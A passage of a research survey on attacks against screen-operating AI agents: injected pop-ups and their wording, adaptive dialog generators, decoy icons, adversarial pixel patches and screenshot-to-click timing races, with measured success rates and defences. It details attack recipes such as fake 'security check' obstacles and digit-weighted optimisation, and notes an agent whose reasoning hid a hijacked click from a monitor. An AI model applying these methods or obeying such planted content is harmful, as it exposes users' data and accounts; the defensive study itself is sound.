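Coordinates matter mainly to screenshot agents. The paper's introduction calls information about position and agent design relatively unnecessary, which is true for set-of-mark agents because the tagging program has already numbered the pop-up. Without coordinates, however, the click rate for screenshot agents fell from 93.3% to 11.3%, because GPT-4 Turbo was poor at locating the pop-up by sight. This protection should shrink as models get better at finding elements on a screen. Knowing how the agent names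 its targets mattered less, since set-of-mark agents that received coordinates instead of a tag number still clicked at 91.8% of exposed steps on OSWorld and 49.3% on VisualWebArena.

These variants test each premise separately. No pop-up in the experiments combines a guessed request with a vague instruction, although an advertiser would usually have to rely on both. Combining them would probably give a result below both 53.9% and 11.3% for a screenshot agent.

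The pop-up's text led agents to click, since they almost never clicked a blank pop-up of the same kind. Halving the pop-up's size hardly changed the result. Timing had a modest effect. When pop-ups appeared only after the seventh step, GPT-4 Turbo clicked on 80.4% of the steps where one was shown when using screenshots, and on 88.1% when using tags. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the record of undisturbed earlier steps kept the agent on task.

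### What the agents wrote before clicking

The agents wrote a short line of reasoning before every action. Zhang and colleagues read 50 such passages from successful attacks on each type of OSWorld agent. The reasoning repeated the target from the pop-up's instruction in 88% of cases for screenshot agents and 90% for set-of-mark agents. Screenshot agents mentioned the "OK" banner in 52% of cases and the hook in 2%. Set-of-mark agents mentioned the hook in 62% and the banner in 6%, probably because they also read the hook in the text descriptor.

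In some cases the reasoning gave no sign of an attack. One agent had to find the status of flights from New York to Columbus, Ohio. It correctly wrote that it would click the "From" field on the airline's page, but the coordinates in its command pointed to the pop-up. The pop-up had affected the agent's grounding but not its stated plan, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have approved the click.

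Agents resisted pop-ups more often when the screen offered a more certain next step. If the user wanted a fact already visible on the page, the agent tended to return the answer. If the request named the terminal and a terminal window was open, the agent typed its commands there, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of command-line text in the models' training data. Other attacks failed only because the agent had declared the task finished or impossible.

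### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

The simplest defence, a line at the end of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, had almost no effect. The agents clicked the pop-ups at 95.9% and 93.4% of exposed steps on OSWorld, slightly more often than without the warning, and at 60.3% on VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents could not tell which element was a pop-up. It appeared in an empty part of the page and did not cover anything as an ordinary pop-up does, which may have made it harder to identify.

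A more specific warning, which added an instruction to ignore on-screen directions about where to click, reduced pop-up clicks on OSWorld to 52.0% for screenshot agents and 72.3% for set-of-mark agents. The rate on VisualWebArena was still 60.2%. The average reduction was only about a quarter. An agent that follows this warning may also skip a step it needs, because legitimate software gives directions about where to click too.

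Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but Zhang and colleagues tried this only with GPT-4 Turbo as a screenshot agent on OSWorld. The agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, and that share rose to 44% after a small change to the pop-up's wording. With the new wording, the agent clicked at only 10.4% of the steps where a pop-up appeared, but a real download or redirection might need only one click. The agent also completed just 8% to 10% of its tasks with the repeated warning, compared with 18% with neither a warning nor an attack, so the defence did little to restore its usefulness.

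Another kind of defence was to label the pop-up as an advertisement, as advertising rules might require of an honest publisher. On OSWorld, replacing the "OK" banner with this label reduced clicks by 26.8 points for screenshot agents and 13.9 points for set-of-mark agents. Some of that drop may have come from removing the fake button, so the text descriptor gives a cleaner test of the notice. Adding an advertisement notice before the hostile text lowered the rate from 91.8% to 77.1% on OSWorld, while deleting the text lowered it to 68.1%. On VisualWebArena, the notice lowered the rate from 62.1% to 56.9%, and deletion lowered it to 42.9%. Deleting the hostile text therefore protected the agent better than labelling it, but the pop-up's picture remained even when the descriptor was empty.

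### Wording evolved from earlier successes

All five models in the original study have been superseded, and Anthropic's API no longer offers the Claude 3 family. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a more refined attack on GPT-4V and four small open models of seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4V is older than the models Zhang and colleagues tested, so the results extend the evidence to newer open models but not to newer commercial ones.

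Lu and colleagues first tested whether a pop-up's appearance or its wording matters more. Over 100 tasks, they kept the wording fixed and varied the position, size and text colour. The attack's success rate ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.3% to 40.0% for GPT-4V. In one position, red text reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-VL from 19.4% to 14.4%, although red might be expected to suggest urgency. These results agree with the earlier finding that a smaller pop-up works nearly as well as a large one.

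EVA then searches for better wording. It shows an agent a pop-up with an action button and a close button, and checks where the agent clicks. A language model rewrites the text to sound more trustworthy if the agent closes the pop-up, or more urgent if the agent ignores it. A second model reads the agent's reasoning when the click alone leaves the outcome unclear. The search needed fewer than two rewrites on average. EVA then extracts general rules from the successful texts and uses them to write new pop-ups for a given website, without seeing the user's request or the agent's reasoning.

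The most effective texts described the pop-up as an obstacle the agent had to clear before it could continue, such as a security check. An agent that believes this can treat the click as part of the user's task. The text need not contain an obviously harmful request, so a defence would have to check whether the obstacle is real.

The main test used 252 tasks on static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. A trial succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button. The average rates, in per cent, were:

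| Model | Starting text | Zhang and colleagues' guessed request | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 26.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4 | 58.9 | 84.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.6 | 42.4 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4V | 23.6 | 44.0 | 61.4 |

The guessed-request pop-up did much better here than the 8.0% it achieved on VisualWebArena, which shows how much the result depends on the pages and models. EVA raised the average for every model, but the claim that it leads consistently on every site is too strong. On Gmail, EVA succeeded against GPT-4V in 18.5% of tasks, while the guessed request succeeded in 49.7%. The guessed request also did better against GUI-Owl on YouTube. EVA developed its rules on the same four sites and with the same five models, so these results do not show how well the rules would transfer to an unfamiliar site or agent.

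Lu and colleagues also propose an "alignment paradox", in which training a model to obey legitimate instructions may make it more likely to obey a pop-up that imitates the system's authority. The mechanism is plausible, and most successful texts for GPT-4V, Qwen3-VL and UI-TARS relied on trust. But the study does not measure how much alignment training each model received, and EVA's average for GPT-4V was within about two points of those for GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. Their related claim that successful texts fill a dense region of possible wordings is based on a plot of successful texts only. Without the failures, the plot cannot show how easily an attacker would land in that region by chance. The short searches are better evidence that effective wording was easy to find for these models.

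### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* includes 50 pop-up tasks for more recent agents. A model writes each pop-up to fit the task in progress, and the agent can trust or reject it. The attack counts as successful if the agent trusts the pop-up in any of three runs. It succeeded on 94% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 92% to 100% with six open models.

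The share of pop-up tasks that the agent failed in all three runs was 60 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet than for Claude Opus, so Sonnet must have failed every time on at least 60% of the tasks. The any-of-three count does not explain this difference between the two models.

The agents' reasoning suggests why Opus, the stronger model, was less vulnerable than Sonnet. Opus considered where a dialog had come from and sometimes noted that it was not a genuine Chrome dialog before dismissing it, while Sonnet took the appearance at face value. In several of the dark-pattern studies, the stronger model was not less vulnerable. A fake system dialog can contain visible signs that it does not belong to the browser, which a model with stronger reasoning can use to detect it, whereas a shop's own pre-ticked box is a genuine part of the page.

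The pop-ups also succeeded on 86% to 100% of tasks in systems where one model plans and another operates the screen. In most of these combinations, the attacks succeeded slightly less often against Sonnet than when it worked alone, but the lowest rate was 86%.

### Fixed and adaptive dialogs on phones

A low success rate for one fixed text is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can revise it would do. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference that revision makes on Android phones. Of their 83 attacks, 39 are fake dialogs inside shopping, map and social apps, and the other 44 place hostile text in ordinary content such as messages and product reviews. For the dialogs, they assume the user has installed an unofficial version of an app, perhaps one that promises to remove advertisements. The attacker controls that app, which is a stronger position than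 an advertiser's, and needs no special permissions to draw a dialog inside it.

Jin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model that finds the click targets, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model for use on the phone itself. A dialog attack succeeded if the agent pressed "Accept". The success rates, in per cent, were:

| How the dialog text was produced | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with grounding model | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
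|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template from an earlier benchmark | 2.6 | 5.1 | 27.4 |
| Written once by a language model | 8.5 | 5.1 | 16.2 |
| Refined with an adapted jailbreak method | 59.8 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| Refined with MobileProbe | 88.9 | 95.7 | 92.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks nearly immune to dialogs written from a fixed template, but it accepted almost nine in ten when the text was refined for the task at hand. MobileProbe first records how the agent performs the task without an attack and picks the screen closest to a consequential decision. It then writes several candidate dialogs, discards those that look implausible, tries others on the agent and rewrites the best ones based on its response. A grade from "ignored" to "fully followed" guides the rewriting, but only an accepted dialog counts as a success. The search stops at the first success or after 15 live runs.

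Some of the increase must come from the repeated attempts. Dialogs that a language model wrote in a single pass succeeded against Gemini in 8.5% of cases. If every task offered the same independent 8.5% chance on each run, 15 runs would produce at least one success in 1 − 0.915¹⁵, or about 74%, of tasks. The share would be lower if some tasks were harder to attack than others. Repetition could therefore explain much of the gain, but probably not all of it. The adapted jailbreak method also had 15 runs but reached only 59.8%, so how the text is revised matters too. Across both kinds of attack, MobileProbe's success rate against Gemini fell from 85.1% to 28.5% when Jin and colleagues removed the refinement step.

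The attacker in this test can rehearse extensively, because during the search MobileProbe runs the target agent on the user's exact task, reads the agent's reasoning and fully controls the simulated phone. The finished dialog doesn't require this access, but a real attacker would have to predict the task well enough to prepare for it. A developer of a popular app could still guess many common tasks and rehearse them on a copy of the agent.

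The study also shows how a fixed test can make an agent look safer than it is. When a human expert chose the screen on which the attack would appear, Gemini never reached that screen in 13.3% of tasks, and GUI-Owl never reached it in 22.9%. A conventional benchmark would record these as failed attacks. Choosing the screen from each agent's earlier route reduced the figures to 4.8% and 6.0%.

Users may not notice a successful attack, because the agent can still finish their task. Among the tasks that Gemini could normally complete, it finished 68.1% even after a successful attack that aimed to leak or alter data. This figure covers both hostile text and dialogs, and for a dialog attack to count as successful, the agent only had to press a button. Ten human reviewers rated the dialogs' content 4.7 out of 5 for authenticity, but rated the requested actions only 3.4 for plausibility. The reviewers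 judged realism and did not have to decide whether to press the button, so their scores don't measure how often people would have accepted.

### A retest on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports the lowest rates for recent commercial models. Saban repeated part of VPI-Bench, a benchmark of instructions hidden in what an agent sees, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent attempted the attacker's action in one of 30 trials with pop-up overlays (3.3%), though with so few trials the 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%. When the hostile text was within the page's normal content, agents attempted the action in five of 20 trials.

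The result suggests that resistance has improved. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports success rates of 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 on VPI-Bench's computer-use tasks. The two tests are not directly comparable because they used different software and task selections, and the earlier figures are not limited to pop-ups.

Saban also wrote 56 attack texts, delivered through pop-ups, hidden text and other parts of the page. On tasks with several steps, they succeeded in none of 140 trials against the same two models, after he excluded a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. In a separate experiment, warnings made no difference, as in 2024, but this time because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 24 trials, even when the system prompt encouraged it to follow instructions on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the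 model's training, not its prompt.

Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers largely to attack text that a program had optimised by trial and reward, which his handwritten versions could not reproduce. That may be true of some of the papers he reviews, but it does not explain the 86% for pop-ups, because Zhang and colleagues used a fixed design and state that they did not optimise the wording. Saban also lists GPT-4o as the target for that figure, which is an average across five models. The difference between his results and the earlier ones more likely comes from better training of newer models and from changes to the pop-ups, since he did not rerun the original ones.

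To test optimised text directly, Saban gave an automated attacker up to five tries on each combination of task and starting text. It failed in all 100 trials. He describes this attacker as weak. It added random strings to prepared messages, and its only feedback was whether the agent had complied. MobileProbe had three times as many tries, rewrote the message in plain language and received feedback on how the agent had responded. Jin and colleagues did not test Claude or GPT models, so it is unknown whether the resistance Saban measured would hold against an attacker like MobileProbe.

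## Decoy icons and altered pixels that shift the click

Attacks on grounding, the step where an agent picks the screen position to click, can work without any instructions on the screen, so an agent that ignores hostile instructions can still click the wrong element. The attacker can add a harmless-looking icon near the target or make small changes to the pixels. The agent's plan stays intact, but it picks the wrong position from the screenshot. This differs from clicks that miss because the screen changed after the agent picked the right position.

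### How a search finds a decoy

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed an attack called interface-element injection. Its decoys are real icons from public collections of phone, web and desktop screenshots. The icons contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for hostile text won't detect them.

A vision-language model, called the editor, receives the screenshot, the instruction for the current step and the location of the correct target. It proposes up to three icons, with a description of each and a box to put it in. A retrieval program finds the closest match to each description in the collection and pastes it into the box. The agent under attack, called the victim, then receives the altered screenshot and gives a position to click.

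Each round tries three such proposals in parallel. If the victim clicks correctly on all three, the search keeps the image that moved the click furthest from the target's centre and adds more icons to it in the next round. It stops at the first miss or after five rounds. The search can therefore query the victim up to 15 times for one screen, and the last image can contain up to 15 added icons.

Two constraints rule out trivial successes. If b is the decoy's box and b* the target's, and e and e* are the images inside them, every decoy must satisfy

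overlap(b, b*) < 0.10 and similarity(e, e*) < 0.60.

Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. The limit on overlap prevents the attack from hiding the target. To measure similarity, another model converts both images into lists of numbers and compares their directions, with 1 meaning identical. The limit on similarity rules out copies of the target.

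Under the overlap limit, a decoy the same size as the target could still hide up to 18% of it. However, the editor's prompt suggests places beside the target, so covering probably explains few of the successes.

A decoy also fails if it looks too different from the target. In a pilot on about 20 screens, a simple prompt produced icons with an average similarity of 0.22, and the victim's click hardly moved. Yang and colleagues then gave the editor six strategies, such as spreading look-alikes along a toolbar or copying the underline of the active tab onto another tab.

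### Missing the target and clicking the decoy

A miss is any click outside the target's box, and a hit on the decoy is a click on an icon the attacker added. An attacker who causes only misses can disrupt a task, but one who causes hits on the decoy can also choose what the agent clicks instead. The icons in these tests were part of a still image, so clicking one had no further effect.

Yang and colleagues used 885 screens on which two small open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, had clicked correctly without an attack. For each model they attacked, they excluded the screens it got wrong before any icons were added, which left about 868 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the percentage of screens on which a model missed at least once. The search chose the icons using UI-TARS's answers.

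| Model | One round | Five rounds | Random icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.1 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.0 | 33.0 | 7.6 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 14.3 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.9 | 51.7 | 23.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 24.6 | 56.5 | 29.3 |

Claude clicked a decoy on 15.3% of screens, and these clicks made up most of its misses. The rate was 23.7% for UI-TARS and 23.3% for GUI-Owl, although GUI-Owl missed far more often. The models almost never clicked random icons. When they missed on screens with random icons, they usually clicked something that was on the original screen.

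Miss rates alone can therefore be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed on 87% of screens with chosen icons, but also on 82% with random ones. It had clicked correctly on only 99 of the 885 original screens, so almost any change may have made it miss.

Claude had to return coordinates immediately, with its reasoning switched off. The test also ended after one click, so it doesn't show whether an agent could avoid the error by reasoning first or correct it after checking the next screenshot.

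### How much the 22.2% depends on repeated tries

The 22.2% figure for Claude counts a screen as a success for the attacker if any of up to 15 attempts causes a miss. After one round, which allows three attempts, the rate is 7.0%. Yang and colleagues report the effect of a single proposal for only two open models. Limiting the first round to one proposal cut the miss rate from 13.0% to 6.2% for UI-TARS and from 23.9% to 10.9% for GUI-Owl. A similar proportional reduction would put Claude's rate between 3% and 4%.

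The comparison with random icons probably exaggerates the benefit of the search. Random placement has no rounds, so Yang and colleagues matched the two methods by number of icons, equating 15 random icons with five rounds. Each random attempt can add three icons, so 15 icons may represent as few as five attempts. In that case, tripling the number of attempts would raise Claude's 3.2% to at most 1 − 0.968³, or about 9%. Icons chosen by the search would still cause more than twice as many misses, compared with the reported 6.9 times as many.

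A fairer comparison gave each of several methods 15 attempts. Against UI-TARS, the original attack caused misses on 33.0% of screens, while two adapted search methods caused misses on about 18%. When the editor still described the icons but a program placed them at random, the rate was 27.4%. Choosing a suitable icon therefore contributed more than finding the best position for it.

The search also uses the correct target on every screen, which an outside attacker would have to guess. Guessing may be easy on a familiar page with one obvious next step, but much harder in the middle of a long task. The attacker must also be able to place icons near the target. An advertiser cannot add a button to another program's toolbar. A page owner can place icons anywhere on the page, but could instead change what the existing buttons do. Decoys are therefore most useful to someone whose content appears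 close to a button that somebody else controls.

### Do the same decoys fool different models?

Yang and colleagues ran the search separately against UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, then tested each set of icons on all the models. UI-TARS missed on 33.0% of screens with icons chosen using its own answers and 34.4% with those chosen using GUI-Owl's. GUI-Owl missed on 51.0% with its own icons and 51.7% with those chosen for UI-TARS. Claude, whose answers neither search used, missed on 22.2% and 21.9% with the two sets.

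They conclude that the models share weaknesses in how they interpret interfaces. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which feedback from a particular victim adds little because the editor can already identify easily confused icons. In either case, an attacker can prepare decoys on an open model and use them against a closed one.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor raised Claude's miss rate from 22.2% to 26.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the editor and victim share. But the same change raised the miss rates of UI-TARS and GUI-Owl by 5 to 9 percentage points, so Claude may simply be a better editor.

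To test whether decoys keep attracting clicks, Yang and colleagues let the search continue after the first miss. UI-TARS clicked a decoy in 22.7% of the later attempts, and GUI-Owl did so in 16.0% when the search was run against that model. With random icons, both rates were below 1%. UI-TARS missed the correct target in about 58% of later attempts with either searched or random icons, so the choice of icons mainly affected where the wrong clicks landed.

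These results are good evidence that the decoys themselves draw clicks. They are weaker evidence that the decoys are "persistent attractors", as Yang and colleagues call them, because the search keeps successful icons on the screen, while random placement does not use the results of earlier attempts. Showing the victim the same successful image repeatedly would test persistence more directly.

Larger models were not always more resistant. In the general-purpose Qwen3-VL family, the miss rate fell from 38.5% for the smallest model to 25.5% for the largest. Among models trained specifically to operate interfaces, OpenCUA's rate rose from 51.6% for the 7B version to 56.5% for the 32B version. EvoCUA-32B was the leading open agent on OSWorld when Yang and colleagues tested it, but it missed on 37.6% of screens. Success on long tasks depends partly on planning and recovery from errors, which don't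 help with a single click.

### Attacking a coordinate digit by digit

An attacker with a model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer and adjust the pixels to change that answer. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this on three models that locate interface elements, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

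To cause a miss, they altered the screenshot until the model's visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers, produced a very different result. At high resolution, this eliminated 59.0% of OS-Atlas's correct answers and 41.3% of UGround's. Ordinary image noise did much less damage, with the largest drop being about 5% for OS-Atlas under blurring.

Sending the click to a chosen place was much harder. The chosen area was a corner region covering 0.04% of the screen, smaller than most icons. The attack succeeded in 0.4% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.9% on UGround. At low resolution, the rates rose to 3.7% and 23.3%.

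Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, improved on these attacks by using the way the models write coordinates. Both models describe positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 and produce a coordinate one digit at a time. A three-digit coordinate c is

c = 100·d₁ + 10·d₂ + d₃.

Changing a click coordinate from 250 to 750 moves the click across half the screen, while changing it to 255 hardly moves it. Both changes raise one digit by five. An attack that only makes the correct text less likely treats the two errors as equally useful.

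To cause a miss, Ran and Zhao average the possible values of each digit, weighted by the model's probabilities, and combine these averages into a coordinate. The attack then changes the pixels to move that coordinate as far as possible from the correct click. Because the averages change smoothly with the pixels, while the written digits jump between values, the attacker can use the averages to work out which way to adjust each pixel.

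Averages work poorly when the attacker wants the agent to click a particular button. If a model gives the digits 1 and 9 equal probability, their average is 5, but the model won't write 5. For this purpose, the attack raises the probability of each desired digit directly by minimising

loss = −Σ aⱼ log pⱼ / Σ aⱼ.

Here pⱼ is the probability of the desired digit in position j, and aⱼ is its place value, such as 100, 10 or 1. An error in the hundreds digit therefore counts a hundred times as much as one in the last digit.

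Ran and Zhao tested only tasks that the models had completed correctly on the original screenshots. With the same limit on pixel changes as in the earlier study, the success rates, in per cent, were:

| Aim | What the attack optimises | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss | Change in the visual encoder's output | 58.5 | 42.2 |
| Any miss | Distance from the correct click | 75.1 | 72.9 |
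| Click on a chosen element | The whole written answer | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Click on a chosen element | Digits, weighted equally | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Click on a chosen element | Digits, weighted by place | 44.9 | 62.7 |

Most of the improvement in reaching a chosen element came from concentrating on the digits and ignoring the rest of the answer, which added 22 points for OS-Atlas and 35 for UGround. Weighting the digits by place added another 10 and 12 points, respectively. The weighting made the final digit less accurate, but buttons are usually wide enough that this doesn't matter. The chosen elements were mostly much larger than the corner region in the earlier study, so the two papers' rates for chosen targets are not directly comparable.

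The attack calculates separate changes for each screenshot and instruction, and spreads them over the whole image. An attacker in the runtime could do this, but an advertiser could not.

The pixel changes are also fragile. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced misses to 19.6% for OS-Atlas and 16.8% for UGround, and clicks on the attacker's chosen element to below 5% for both. The compression itself probably caused some of the remaining misses, since it lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%. Ran and Zhao did not test an attacker who prepared for compression, so these results don't show how well it would defend against one.

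### Image patches that make an agent write commands

Malicious image patches, an earlier kind of pixel attack, need to change only part of the screen. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered about one-seventh of it, in either a desktop background or a social media picture. They aimed to make the model write an entire program chosen by the attacker, which the agent's software could then run. This goes further than shifting a click, but it too requires no readable instruction on the screen.

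A patch optimised for one request and one screen worked every time in that setting, but never on a different screen. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised patches over 12 requests and 12 screens together. On new requests and screens, these patches worked every time when the model always produced its most likely output, and in 75% to 90% of cases when it sampled at random. When a different program tagged the screen elements, they worked in 40% to 98% of cases without random sampling.

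A trial counted as successful if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's program. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed the effect further, from the model's output to changes on the computer. They used three measures:

- T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the complete target command.
- TAPR is the share in which the action parser, the software that converts the output into actions, recognises the target action.
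- E2E-ASR is the share in which a check of the computer's final state finds the intended change, such as a deleted folder or a stopped service.

They tested five open models on two web pages containing a patch of 700 by 500 pixels. Each model faced 120 cases, which combined 15 attacker goals, the two pages and four harmless user tasks. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR |
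|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

Of the 600 cases, 507 produced the command, 282 produced a recognised action and 122 changed the computer as the attacker intended. UI-TARS wrote the command every time but never caused the change, often because it clicked the wrong place or repeated the same action. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 completed attacks, and the other four models completed an average of 11.5% of the attacks tried on them.

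The fall from 84.5% to 47.0% doesn't measure the parser's effect alone. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe T-ASR as an offline measure in their method but include it among the online results. They also report cases where the patch produced the command on saved screenshots but failed to on the live page. Browser rendering, cropping and compression can alter a patch before it reaches the model, so some of the loss probably occurred before the parser received anything.

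The choice of tasks may have helped the attacker, since all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and type something. An agent that was only reading a page would have had to depart further from its task. E2E-ASR also counts some attacks as successful before the harm is complete, such as when the agent copies a private key to another folder on the same computer but the attacker has not yet received it.

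The patches worked only at the exact position the attacker had prepared them for. In a separate test, one patch produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight shifted positions. A different scroll position or window size could therefore defeat the attack. The user might not notice a successful attack. In one case, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to installing the software the user had requested.

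### Access to the model and transfer to closed ones

The attacks need different kinds of access:

| Attack | Access to a model | Control of the screen | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface-element injection | Answers from a similar model | Places near the target | Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed on 22% of screens |
| Visual-encoder attack | Weights of the visual encoder | Whole screenshot | Misses in 14.2% or 54.7% of cases, depending on direction |
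| Digit-by-digit attack | All weights | Whole screenshot | Misses in 17.0% or 38.6%, chosen element in 3.4% or 8.7% |
| Malicious image patches | All weights | About one-seventh of the screen | No effective transfer to a fourth Llama model |
| AgentHijack patches | All weights | One fixed region | Each model faced only patches made for it |

Only interface-element injection has been measured on a closed commercial model. For the other attacks, the attacker would have to prepare the image on an open model and hope that it also worked on the closed one. The percentages for the visual-encoder and digit-by-digit attacks come from Ran and Zhao, who tested images made for OS-Atlas on UGround and images made for UGround on OS-Atlas. In both attacks, the images made for UGround had the higher rates. OS-Atlas and UGround are both built on Qwen2-VL, so transfer to an unrelated closed model may well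 be weaker.

Precise control transferred least well between models. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch for three Llama models, and it worked on all three in at least nine out of ten cases. It failed on a fourth Llama model, although it made that model slightly more likely to write the attacker's program.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if hundreds of millions of people used agents. That estimate depends on how many agents run a model for which the attacker has prepared the patch. Users of closed models have some protection because the attacker cannot obtain the weights, whereas the attacker can download those of an open model.

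## Screens that change between the screenshot and the click

An agent can choose the right button and give its exact position but still click something else, because the screen may change while the model is working. Jiang and colleagues found an example on the Forbes home page that involves no attacker. An agent trying to continue reading takes its screenshot before the page has finished loading. An advertisement then appears over part of the area it is about to click, and the click opens the advertiser's page. A person would usually notice the advertisement and avoid it, but the agent doesn't look again until after it has clicked.

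### One click, two elements

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, a flaw in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. In a classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever is there. If an attacker swaps the file for a link to a protected one in between, the program opens the protected file. Operating systems offer two remedies. The program can keep a reference to the file itself instead of its path, or it can combine the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt. An agent that clicks by position has no reference to the element, and browsers offer no general way to freeze a page while an outside program decides what to do.

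For an agent, the check happens when the runtime takes the screenshot, and the use happens when the click reaches the screen. The time between them is the observation-to-action gap. A race occurs when the screen changes during this gap so that the same action refers to something else, which Jiang and colleagues write as Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). This definition covers values as well as elements, so it includes an agent that presses the right button but pays $700 after agreeing to $500. Xu's narrower definition for desktops requires the click's position to lie inside the intended element at the time of the screenshot and inside an attacker-controlled element at the time of the click. The Forbes advertisement fits only the first definition.

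A related race can occur between two of an agent's steps. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in an unrelated paper also called *Mind the Gap*, study agents that read a record with one tool call and act on it with the next, while someone else changes the record between the two calls. The races in this section happen within a single step, between a screenshot and the click planned from it.

Xu measured the gap on ten OSWorld tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 in an Ubuntu virtual machine. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Suppose a shopper's agent is about to press "Place Order" at position (140, 247), and an attacker's window appears there one second after the screenshot:

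| Seconds after the screenshot | What is at (140, 247) | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The "Place Order" button | The runtime sends the screenshot to the model |
| 1 | The attacker's button | The model is still choosing an action |
| 6.51 | The attacker's button | The runtime delivers click(140, 247) |

The attacker's button is in place for 5.51 seconds before the click arrives if the gap between screenshot and click is average, and for 2.18 seconds if the gap is the shortest measured. Drawing a window takes only tens of milliseconds, so the attacker doesn't need precise timing.

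Ten tasks are a small sample, and the gap varies with the task and the model. In Xu's later tests, it averaged 4.06 seconds for Claude on a simple checkout page and once reached 35.2 seconds for Qwen3.6-plus. Faster models will shorten the gap, but they would have to be many times faster to leave an attacker too little time to draw a window. When a model plans several actions from one screenshot, the gap is longer for the last action than for the first.

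### Correct clicks that fail without an attacker

Ordinary changes to the screen are enough to make a competent agent fail. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, ran agents on five small tasks under three conditions. In the first, the screen stayed the same while the agent worked. In the second, the agent received screenshots of a changing screen, but an answer that was right for the original screen still counted as correct. In the third, the task itself changed over time, as it would in normal use.

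One task was to click a balloon drifting across the screen at 8 pixels per second. The agent always succeeded in the first two conditions and never in the third. In the third, it found the balloon correctly in its screenshot and clicked before the deadline, but the balloon had already moved. In another task, the agent had to click a notification that vanished after 4 seconds. It took 5.3 seconds, so its success rate again fell from 100% to 0%. Many benchmarks keep the screen unchanged until the agent acts, which hides both kinds of failure.

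Chen and Wang separate four failures that a single measurement of response time would lump together:

- **Missed:** the relevant change comes and goes before the agent observes it.
- **Stale:** a newer view is available, but the agent acts on the older one.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
- **Late:** the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

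An agent that checks the screen again just before clicking can correct a decision based on an outdated screenshot, but it will still miss any change that happens between that check and the click.

### Web pages that change on purpose

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on DynWeb, a benchmark with nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. The real cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people are editing.

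| What changes | Example | Seven agents that click by position | Three agents that use element references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements appear or move | A subscription box takes the place of the link to an article | Failed all 5 cases | Resisted all 5 |
| Values change | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | Failed all 7 | Failed all 7 |
| Something expires | A one-time login code runs out | Failed both | Failed both |

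Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use resisted the first kind of change, because their references still reached the right element after the layout had shifted. Resistance here depends on how an agent acts, not how it reads the page. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every case.

Element references don't help when the price changes, because the reference still points to the same "Buy" button. They also cannot keep a login code valid. Every agent therefore failed on at least two of the three kinds of change.

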